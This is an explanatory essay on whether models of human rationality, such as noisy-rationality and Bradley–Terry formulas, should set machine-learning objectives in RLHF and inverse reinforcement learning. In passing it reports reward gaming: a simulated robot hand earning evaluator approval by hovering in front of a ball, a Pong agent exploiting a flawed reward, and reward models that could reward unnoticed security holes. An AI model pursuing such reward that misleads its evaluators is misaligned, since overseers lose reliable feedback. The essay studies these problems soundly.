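# Whether models of human rationality should set objectives for machine learning systems

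## How a machine gets an objective from human behaviour

Many machine learning systems learn their objective, the quantity that training increases or reduces, from human behaviour. A chess program's objective is easy to state because the rules define a win, but nobody knows how to write down an objective for most of what people want from a machine. Engineers therefore collect evidence, such as demonstrations of a task, choices between two outputs, or clicks, and have the system infer an objective that would explain it.

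Inferring an objective from people's choices requires an assumption about how they choose. Engineers might assume that people always pick the best option, that they pick it most of the time, or that they are predictably biased towards the longest answer. The same choice can fit all three assumptions, so the inferred objective depends on which one the engineers make.

### From behaviour to reward

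A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or output, and it can serve as an objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. So they showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which was better. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

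A learned reward can also be wrong, and training then optimises the agent for the wrong objective. When the same team fitted a reward for the video game Pong using only comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley. Incomplete data caused that failure, but a wrong assumption about people can also make the learned reward wrong.

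A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action it might take. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that could explain an agent's observed behaviour.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of why observing behaviour is not enough to infer an objective. A traveller takes a direct train instead of a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. If people choose perfectly, and the faster route is the better choice for anyone in a hurry, the traveller must care about something other than speed, such as a quiet journey. But perhaps the traveller wants only to arrive early and avoids plans that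 one missed connection would ruin. Both explanations fit the choice, but a machine that booked future trips based on the first would get them wrong if the second were true.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to shape large language models, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. Developers first train the model to imitate good human-written answers. Then raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its behaviour before this step.

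In one published comparison, a rater chose between two answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, more cautious and many times longer. The label does not record which of these qualities the rater was rewarding.

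Clicks can also be a poor guide to what people find rewarding. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many papers on recommender systems describe systems designed to show people the items they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that these are the items they find most rewarding. But people can spend a whole evening watching videos they don't enjoy.

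All these methods need a human model, an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs produce their choices. Skalse and Abate call this a behavioural model and note that building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Working systems use much simpler models.

### A formula for imperfect choice

The most common human model in machine learning is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors. In symbols, the probability of a choice $c$ is

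$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of } c)$$

The probability of each option is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all available options. The rationality parameter, $\beta$ (beta), measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When beta is zero, every option is equally likely, and as beta grows without limit, the probability that the person takes the best one approaches 1. Researchers also call the model Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical physics with the same form.

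"Value" in the formula means the reward itself when the person makes a single choice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses this one-step form. For a task with many steps, Skalse and Abate give a version in which the value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it and then acting perfectly, with later rewards counting for less. This is a slightly odd model, because the person can make a mistake at every step but values each action as if no more mistakes would follow. A similar model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for random behaviour. An agent that follows it tends to avoid plans that depend on getting every step right, so it might well take the direct train.

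With only two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is now standard in RLHF. If the options have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so a machine can learn only reward differences from comparisons.

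Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. At a beta of 1, a person chooses the better answer with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or 7.39 divided by 10.11, which is 73%. At a beta of 3, the probability rises to 95%.

A learning system has to do this calculation in reverse, inferring the rewards from the percentages. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1 at a beta of 1, but 0.5 at a beta of 2. More comparisons of the same kind can't show which beta is right, because only the product of beta and the gap enters the formula, so someone has to supply beta. RLHF usually treats it as a fixed constant, and most current Bayesian IRL methods leave it to the designer, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

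If beta is the same for every rater and every question, a wrong value scales all the rewards by the same factor and does not change their order. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a constant spread anyway, which removes most of the problem.

Assuming the same beta for all raters distorts the inferred rewards when their actual betas differ. Suppose raters prefer the better option 73% of the time in each of two comparisons, one made by careful raters with a beta of 2 and the other by tired raters with a beta of 0.5. The true reward gaps are 0.5 and 2, respectively. A system that assumes a beta of 1 throughout would treat the two improvements as equally valuable, although the second is worth four times as much as the first.

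The size of the rewards also matters when training weighs them against something else, such as the drift penalty in RLHF. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1 and the starting model gives answers A and B equally often. Under Liu and colleagues' formula for the best policy, the trained model would give A 73% of the time if A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and 62% of the time if it is 0.5 higher.

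### Random slips and predictable errors

People also fall short of perfect choice in ways other than noise. Economists traditionally assumed a person who has full information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can calculate which is best. Herbert Simon thought this "economic man" needed drastic revision. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that the task was to describe behaviour that fits the information and computing power people really have. Bounded rationality means decision making under limits of time, knowledge, memory and computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to a 1957 book by Simon.

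Simon's example is a person selling a house who settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before the next one comes. The seller can take the first offer above that price without forecasting all later offers. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon added that the standard for what counts as acceptable rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

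Simon tried a similar rule on two chess positions. Looking sixteen moves ahead (eight for each player) would mean about $10^{24}$ legal variations, and the rule cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. But satisficing misleads an observer who expects people to maximise. Such an observer would see the seller accept $16,000 when better offers were probably on the way, and conclude that the seller was in a hurry.

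Some departures from the best choice are random errors, such as when a rater means to click on the left-hand answer and clicks on the right-hand one. Others are systematic biases, which go in a predictable direction and so do not average out. For example, longer answers look more helpful, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this bias among the common sources of error in RLHF preference data.

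Accidental errors are fairly easy to handle. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. In the plain formula, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the reward gap widens. With the 10% allowance and a beta of 1, a 73% preference implies a reward gap of about 1.13 instead of 1, so the estimate changes only a little and the better answer still has the higher reward.

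A bias can even reverse the preference that a system infers. Suppose a short answer is worth 2 and a long one 1, but length makes the long answer look 1.5 better than it is. At a beta of 1, raters choose the short answer only 38% of the time. A system that treats every error as chance will conclude that the long answer is better, and collecting more comparisons would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

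Having raters work separately does not remove a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions under which paid raters work could shift their preferences in the same direction, and that the learned reward could reflect that shift. The paper presents this as a plausible and testable source of distortion but does not show that it happens.

### Three uses of a human model

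An objective can include a model of human behaviour without many people noticing. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut in RLHF, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry link between reward differences and choices. The original video-clip method also makes an assumption about raters, which Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote. Their formula adds up the reward over a whole clip with equal weight, as if raters did not care when things happen in it, so it does not fit a rater who judges a clip mostly by its ending.

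Other researchers use a human model deliberately, to correct for errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own beta. A language model first estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and the method then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which a comparison starts to lose much of its weight and $k$ controls how abruptly that happens. A choice that looks biased gets a beta near zero and hardly affects the learned reward. The correction is a cautious one, since beta never goes below zero: the method can ignore a suspect choice but cannot read it as evidence for the opposite preference. It also rests on a premise that Horter and colleagues state openly, that people have true preferences which bias sometimes hides.

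The remaining use keeps the human model in the objective. A human-aware loss is a training loss that contains a model of how people perceive value, such as prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. Suppose someone minds losing $100 more than they enjoy winning $100. A designer who is correcting for errors may try to remove that asymmetry from the data, while one using a human-aware loss keeps it because that is how the outcome will feel to the person. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys a broader version of the idea, in which designers give machines human-like heuristics to make them more efficient or easier to explain.

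The choice of human model can determine what a system pursues, but it is not obvious that it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive theories, which explain or predict the decisions people make, from normative theories, which set the standards for evaluating them. A human model is descriptive, but an objective works as a standard because any change that raises it counts as an improvement during training. The question is whether models of human rationality should set the objectives of machine learning systems, and if so, which models and in which of these roles. There are four main positions.

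- Assume random errors: keep the noisy-rationality formula, which has both practical and theoretical defences, and accept that it is only roughly true.
- Model the mistakes and correct for them: work out how people go wrong, perhaps with the help of resource rationality (the theory that people make good use of limited mental resources), and infer what they would have chosen otherwise.
- Build human biases into the loss: train the system on value as people perceive it, distortions included.
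- Take the objective from elsewhere: use results that a program can verify, or, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, standards that the people affected have agreed for the system's role.

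## The case for treating people as rational with random errors

Psychologists and economists used the noisy-rationality formula long before machine learning researchers did, and several quite different arguments lead to it. Two are the most important. One starts from a rule about how choices change when the available options change, and the other starts from what an observer may fairly assume about someone whose mistakes are unexplained.

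### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they should still do so when juice is available. This property is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The noisy-rationality formula follows from the axiom. Each drink can be given a weight equal to its odds of being chosen over coffee, so that tea has a weight of 2, coffee 1 and juice, say, 1. Under the axiom these weights are the same on every menu, so the chance of picking a drink is its weight divided by the total weight of the drinks available. Tea is therefore chosen 2/3 of the time from the two-drink menu and 2/4 of the time from the three-drink menu. Any positive weight $v$ can be written as $e^{\beta r}$ for some number $r$,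 which gives the formula.

The axiom gives each option a stable number $r$ that predicts choice, but treating $r$ as a reward requires the further assumption that it measures value. A familiar brand may have a high $r$ because people recognise it, whether or not it serves them well.

According to Decision Science News, Luce offered his axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice, and deliberately left out the similarity between options. The axiom can rarely be tested in full because Luce's derivation needs choice data from every possible menu, a problem that *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* aims to solve. When people choose between two options, as RLHF raters usually do, the corresponding condition is the product rule, which requires odds to multiply. If tea beats coffee 2 to 1 and coffee beats juice 3 to 1, tea must beat juice 6 to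 1.

### The maximum-entropy argument

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the formula while trying to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from their GPS records. They described each route by counts of its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. They assumed that a route's reward was a weighted sum of those counts and set out to find the weights.

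An earlier method looked for behaviour whose average feature counts matched the drivers'. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, such behaviour earns as much reward as the drivers' behaviour, whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of routes have the same averages, so matching the averages does not determine which mixture to choose.

Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability most evenly. Any other mixture would favour some routes for reasons that the data do not contain. Maximising entropy while holding the averages fixed is a standard calculus problem, in which each feature $k$ gets a multiplier $\theta_k$, and the solution is

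$$P(\text{route}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k \theta_k f_k\Big)$$

where $f_k$ is the route's count of feature $k$. The multipliers serve as the reward weights. The exponential comes from the mathematics of entropy, and nobody has to believe that drivers compute one.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same argument to a person who satisfices. Suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the person's reward falls short of the best by 0.5 on average. They might split their choices evenly between the top two, or take the best three-quarters of the time and the worst otherwise. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average is 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, which matches the noisy-rationality formula with a beta of about 0.83. A smaller average shortfall would give a larger beta.

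Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's house seller refuses every offer below $15,000, whereas the Boltzmann formula fixes only an average and leaves some chance of accepting any offer, however bad. The derivation also applies only to an observer who knows nothing else about the person. An observer who knows that raters favour long answers can add that as a constraint, which changes the maximum-entropy solution. The argument is therefore a good reason to start with the formula, but a weaker reason to keep using it after learning more about the person.

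The formula predicted taxi drivers' routes fairly well. On 7,403 trips held out from training, its predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%, and a rival method that looks for a reward under which the drivers' routes are clearly the best scored 75.3%. But the test measured only prediction, and even if a model predicted a driver's habits perfectly, it could still be wrong to treat them as preferences.

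### Beta as a limit on effort

Beta can also have a psychological meaning. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe imprecise choice as a balance between the value of the outcomes and the cost of making choice less random, which they measure with entropy. In the simplest version of this idea, a person picks the choice probabilities $P$ that maximise

$$\text{expected reward} + \frac{1}{\beta} \times \text{entropy of } P$$

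The solution is again the noisy-rationality formula, where $1/\beta$ is the effort needed per unit of precision. When a rater is tired or a question is difficult, precision takes more effort and $\beta$ is lower. We should also expect people to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

On this reading, random errors are a sensible way to save effort, which makes it easier to defend inferring the reward behind people's choices despite their errors. But the model measures effort by entropy, which depends only on how the probabilities are spread. In this model, telling two nearly identical options apart therefore takes no more effort than telling apart two very different ones.

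### Many kinds of feedback, one reward

The owner of a household robot might demonstrate a task, compare two attempts, push the robot's arm aside and finally hit the off switch. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as approximately rational choices under a single reward function, and call them reward-rational choices. For each kind of behaviour, the designer specifies the options the person had and a grounding, which is a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. This is needed because the reward function scores only what the robot does.

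| What the person does | The person's options | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two attempts | The two attempts | The attempt itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path they could have shown | The path itself |
| Pushes the robot | Every possible push | The planned path with a smooth bend at that point |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Staying put from then on, or finishing the plan |

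The noisy-rationality formula gives the probability of each piece of feedback under any candidate reward. If the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply, and Bayes' rule turns the product into a belief about the reward.

Suppose a robot can stand still, go round a rug or cross it. Standing still is worth 0 and going round is worth 1. Crossing is worth −1 if the owner wants to protect the rug and 2 if they want to save time. The robot doesn't know which the owner wants, so it starts with even odds and a beta of 1. The owner first demonstrates going round, which has a probability of 0.67 if they care about the rug and 0.24 if they care about time, so the chance that they care about the rug rises to 73%. When asked to compare the two routes, the owner prefers going round to crossing, and that chance rises to 90%. Then the robot starts to cross the rug and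 the owner pushes it onto the path around it. If the robot treats the push as a choice of going round over crossing, the chance rises to 97%.

The calculation depends on having the right list of options. If an owner never noticed a third way round, the calculation should not treat it as an option they rejected. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong list can make the inference worse.

The framework is still in use. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* to work out which kind of feedback narrows down the reward most. With five queries, demonstrations left the fewest possible rewards, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can rank paths from anywhere in the space of possible behaviour. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in small simulated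 worlds, where demonstrations helped most at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Both analyses set beta to infinity, so they show that a common formula is convenient but do not test the assumption about errors.

### Why engineers keep using it

The formula has only one parameter for human error, and engineers often set its value in advance. Fitting the formula also takes little computation. The number of possible routes across a city grows exponentially with their length, but Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm adds up their probabilities without listing them. When the outcome of each action is certain, the fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. For comparisons between two answers, Liu and colleagues show that the problem reduces to logistic regression, a familiar statistical method, if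 the reward is a weighted sum of features. The same mathematics can be used to identify the comparisons most worth collecting, which are those between very different answers whose outcome is hard to predict.

The formula also does not require a settled account of human psychology. A designer who wants to correct for specific biases needs a list of them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want to replace noisy rationality, acknowledge that any such list depends on current knowledge and may miss important biases. A team training a reward model now can't wait for a complete list. This is a strong argument for using the formula, but it does not make the formula accurate. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot with a wrong model of humans may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

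Current RLHF still leans heavily on the formula in its Bradley–Terry form, and Liu and colleagues' derivation of direct preference optimisation shows where it comes in. With a drift penalty of weight $\tau$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Turning this around gives the reward of an answer $y$:

$$r(y) = \tau \log \frac{\text{new probability of } y}{\text{starting probability of } y} + \text{a constant for the question}$$

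The constant is impractical to calculate because it involves every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels and developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Some newer methods keep the formula but let beta vary between raters or topics, while others rely on the formula less. Liu and colleagues describe objectives that use the probability that people prefer one answer to another, without assuming an underlying reward. They also describe a method that converges on the right answer even if the preference model is wrong, provided that its model of the starting policy is right.

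### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom fails when options are near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the blue bus equally and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The formula gives each of the three equally good options a third of the trips, so the buses' combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire works out the sensible prediction of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

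A learning system would make the opposite mistake. If its data showed the commuter driving half the time and taking each bus a quarter of the time, it would calculate odds of 2 to 1 for the car over either bus. At a beta of 1, that implies a reward gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when the true gap is zero.

The nested logit model fixes this by putting the buses in a group and adding a parameter for how similar they are. The original formula is the special case in which the group makes no difference. But someone has to decide which options belong together, which is easy for buses and much harder for paragraphs of text.

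The right answer is not always clear, either. Ziebart and colleagues discuss three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. They criticise the version of noisy rationality that works one turn at a time, because it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. Those same probabilities make sense for the buses. For a driver, the right answer presumably depends on whether the two overlapping routes feel like different routes.

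RLHF avoids the simplest form of the problem because raters usually compare two answers at a time. The commuter would be indifferent between any two of the three options, and equal rewards fit that perfectly. But if the red bus were a dollar cheaper, the commuter might pick it over the blue bus 95% of the time, or 19 to 1, and still be almost indifferent between the red bus and the car. The product rule doesn't allow this. Since the blue bus ties with the car, the red bus must also beat the car 19 to 1. Two answers that differ by a single typo could cause the same problem, because raters nearly always choose the clean one and the reward model learns a large gap for a trivial improvement.

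### When no single reward fits

Pooling the judgements of several people can also break the product rule. If three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. At a beta of 1, each of these preferences requires a reward gap of 0.69. The gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, but three gaps of 0.69 add up to 2.08. The best-fitting single reward therefore scores all three answers equally and predicts 50% for every comparison.

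Dong and colleagues' theorem concerns how finely a reward model distinguishes between answers. The model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and scores the list. A coarse representation treats some different answers as identical and loses real preferences between them. A finer one recovers those preferences but can also expose preference cycles that the coarse one hid. They prove that the excess loss, or how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible, is exactly the sum of the loss from merging answers and the loss from cycles. As the representation gains detail, the lower bound on the first part cannot rise, and the lower bound on the second cannot fall. Collecting more comparisons does not remove the loss from cycles, which remains even when everyone's preference probabilities are known exactly.

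The most detailed representation is therefore not always the best. In experiments with joke ratings and sushi rankings, representations of intermediate size often had the lowest total loss. The same tradeoff applies to direct preference optimisation. Training the representation and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best balance.

Defenders of noisy rationality can fairly reply that every rater in Dong and colleagues' model follows the noisy-rationality formula. The cycles appear only when the system averages people who want different things, so the theorem counts against using a single reward for everyone but not against modeling each person as noisily rational. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that fit individuals or groups separately, which could remove such cycles. But fitting separate models means giving up the usual practice of pooling all the comparisons, and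 a company that offers everyone the same assistant would still need some other rule for choosing between A, B and C.

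## The case for modelling people's mistakes and correcting for them

A system that uses the noisy-rationality formula can mistake a bias for a preference, so some researchers would rather model people's mistakes and correct for them. Kleinberg et al. (2023) make the general case in *The Inversion Problem*, arguing that many algorithms predict behaviour when their designers want to know something else, such as what a person prefers or what an expert would conclude on reflection.

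### The smart pantry

The main example is an imaginary smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. This works well for milk, but the owner has a weakness for Doritos and copes by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always disappear, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

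Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The designer cares about a mental state but has data only on behaviour, and so must work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and the crew needs physics to turn that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, a designer needs psychology to infer preferences from choices. More data on choices is not enough. Data from a thousand more evenings of eating Doritos would improve the forecast of what the owner eats next, but would not show whether the owner was glad to have eaten them.

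The problem also affects systems that imitate experts. Developers usually train X-ray software on radiologists' diagnoses, since they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and software trained to predict their diagnoses also learns the mistakes they make when tired. Kleinberg et al. know of no medical system that corrects for this. Developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

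Their best evidence from a real product is an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders friends' posts ranked them lower when the friend was of a different race (in the United States) or religion (in India) from the user, even though users said in a survey that they valued both groups' posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, whom users choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. Users may have given the survey socially acceptable answers, but a laboratory experiment also supported this finding, since time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

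Partial corrections can already help. People click on the top search results partly because they are at the top, and search engineers improved their rankings by measuring this effect in eye-tracking studies and correcting for it. Kleinberg et al. suggest surveying a small group of users about what they really want, learning how their clicks relate to their answers, and applying the result to everyone else. They admit no general technique exists yet. Psychologists can often say which way a bias pushes people, but correcting for it also requires knowing how far it pushes them.

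All of this assumes a particular view of what counts as a preference. Kleinberg et al. take preferences to be what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already shown how such an inversion could work in a small simulated town. A noisy-rationality system fixes its account of how people choose and then infers the rewards. Their method treats both as unknown. It considers many possible people, each with a description $\theta$ that covers

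- how much they value each outcome,
- what they believe about the world,
- how steeply they discount delayed rewards,
- whether they foresee their own temptations, and
- how random their choices are.

For each description, a program works out how likely such a person would be to act as the observed person did. This program is a planner, the part of a human model that turns rewards into behaviour, mistakes included. Bayes' rule then gives

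$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta) \times P(\theta)$$

where $P(\theta)$ is how plausible the description was before anyone saw the actions. Noisy rationality is the special case in which the person has correct beliefs and does not discount.

The bias they study most closely is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first moments of delay and slowly after that. A reward that arrives after a delay of $d$ is worth

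$$\frac{\text{value}}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes they change their mind.

Suppose a person sets out to eat. A doughnut shop is three steps away, and a vegetarian café is two steps further along the same road. The doughnut is worth 6 to them and the café's meal is worth 10. With $k$ equal to 1, the two options look like this:

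| Where the person is | Doughnut | Meal | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/(1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10/(1 + 5) = 1.67 | Meal |
| Beside the doughnut shop | 6/(1 + 0) = 6 | 10/(1 + 2) = 3.33 | Doughnut |

So the person heads for the café, reaches the doughnut shop and goes in.

A noisy-rationality model gets this badly wrong. If the person's choices are also somewhat random, with a beta of 1, the gap of 2.67 at the shop door means they buy the doughnut 94% of the time. A system that assumes no discounting will infer that the doughnut is worth 2.67 more than the meal, when the meal is actually worth 4 more than the doughnut. Adding observations from the start of the walk helps only a little, because the person picks the café 54% of the time there and no single reward gap fits both percentages. With equal numbers of observations from the two places, the best-fitting gap still favours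 the doughnut by 0.83.

The richer model can use the conflict between the two percentages. If $k$ and beta are both known to be 1, the choices at the door show that the doughnut's value minus a third of the meal's is 2.67. The choices at the start show that a sixth of the meal's value minus a quarter of the doughnut's is 0.17. Only the true values, 6 for the doughnut and 10 for the meal, satisfy both equations.

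Even a single walk is informative. If there is no randomness, someone who sets out for the café and then stops for a doughnut must value the meal at more than 1.5 times the doughnut, because they set out for it, and at less than 3 times, because they stopped. Evans and colleagues likewise found in their own example that either the person's choices were very random or the person preferred the café, but not by too much.

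The person in this example is what economists call naive, because they do not foresee that they will change their mind. A sophisticated person is just as impatient but predicts it. Suppose the meal is worth 12 and a back road reaches the café in six steps without passing the doughnut shop. The sophisticated person knows they would give in at the shop door, where the doughnut would be worth 6 to them and the meal only 4. So they compare the back road, worth 12/7 or 1.71, with going straight for the doughnut, worth 1.5, and take the back road. In a model without temptation, the detour could only be a mistake or a preference for longer walks.

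### Comparing the model with human observers

Evans and colleagues then asked whether people looking at maps of such walks would draw the same conclusions as the model. In the first of three experiments, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, and rated explanations for a new trip. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the walker stopped for a doughnut, and avoiding temptation highest when the walker took the long way round.

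The earlier trips had given the participants a strong hint, which makes that result less impressive. Another 71 people saw a single walk without the hint and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that another doughnut shop was closer, more often than temptation. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation, since temptation can explain the walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

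In the most telling experiment, 50 people saw three trips, two of which ended at a doughnut shop and one at the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The model that allowed for it gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, close to the 54% of participants who thought so. But the margin of error on the participants' figure was seven points, so an even split is quite possible.

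All three experiments also judge the model against human opinion. They suggest that the model reasons somewhat as an onlooker would, but the onlooker could be wrong, and there was no real walker to ask. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard was a priority for later work.

### False beliefs about how things work

A driver who brakes too late on an icy road and slides past the stop line probably wanted to stop at the line. A system that assumes drivers know how ice behaves would infer that the driver wanted to stop beyond it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, therefore drop the assumption that people know what their actions will do. They keep the noisy-rationality formula but calculate each action's value using the person's own beliefs about its effects.

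Their method has two stages. First, the person performs tasks whose goals the system already knows, and the system infers from their errors what they believe about the controls. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers what the person wants in new tasks. The first stage needs several tasks, because with only one, the system could explain everything by supposing that the person thinks every button leads straight to the goal. In a simulated maze, a rival method that tried to learn the beliefs and the rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

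Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added a program that used each button press to infer where the player expected the craft to go, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game carried out the actions they intended, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the help and 2.75 without it.

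This is good evidence that people act on mistaken beliefs which a machine can estimate and use. It is weaker evidence that a machine can learn people's objectives, because the helper needed only the player's next intended position, not their reward function. The reward-learning test used simulated people whose false beliefs the researchers had designed. The imagined physics in the continuous tasks, including Lunar Lander, had at most seven adjustable numbers, and describing someone's mistaken beliefs about medicine or the law would take many more.

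### What evaluators think they are judging

People who rate AI outputs can be mistaken about what the AI did. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence in favour of grasping the ball and not of hovering in front of it.

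They describe each output by its features and assume that an evaluator scores it by adding up

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{features}} (\text{how much of it they think is there}) \times (\text{how much they value it})$$

The true value of the output has the same form, but with the amounts that are really there.

One of their examples involves code with a security hole, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 3 and a security hole at −5. They give a score of 3 both to a clean program and to a working program with a hole they fail to notice. A system that detects the hole, and assumes the reviewer saw it too, will infer that holes do no harm. If the system instead accounts for the reviewer's mistake, these scores give it no information about holes. Any value for a hole would fit them, even a positive one, so the system could still end up rewarding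 holes. But if the reviewer spots the hole in a third program and gives it −2, the system can subtract the 3 for working code and infer a value of −5 for the hole. It can then lower the score of the program whose hole the reviewer missed.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. If the features of every real output can be written as a weighted sum of the features of outputs that evaluators believe they saw, then the feedback determines the true values. But the theorem assumes that the system has an accurate model of what evaluators believe, and nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone of what they fail to notice. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a capable AI model instead, as long as weighted sums of those features can express the person's own concepts, but they do not test this.

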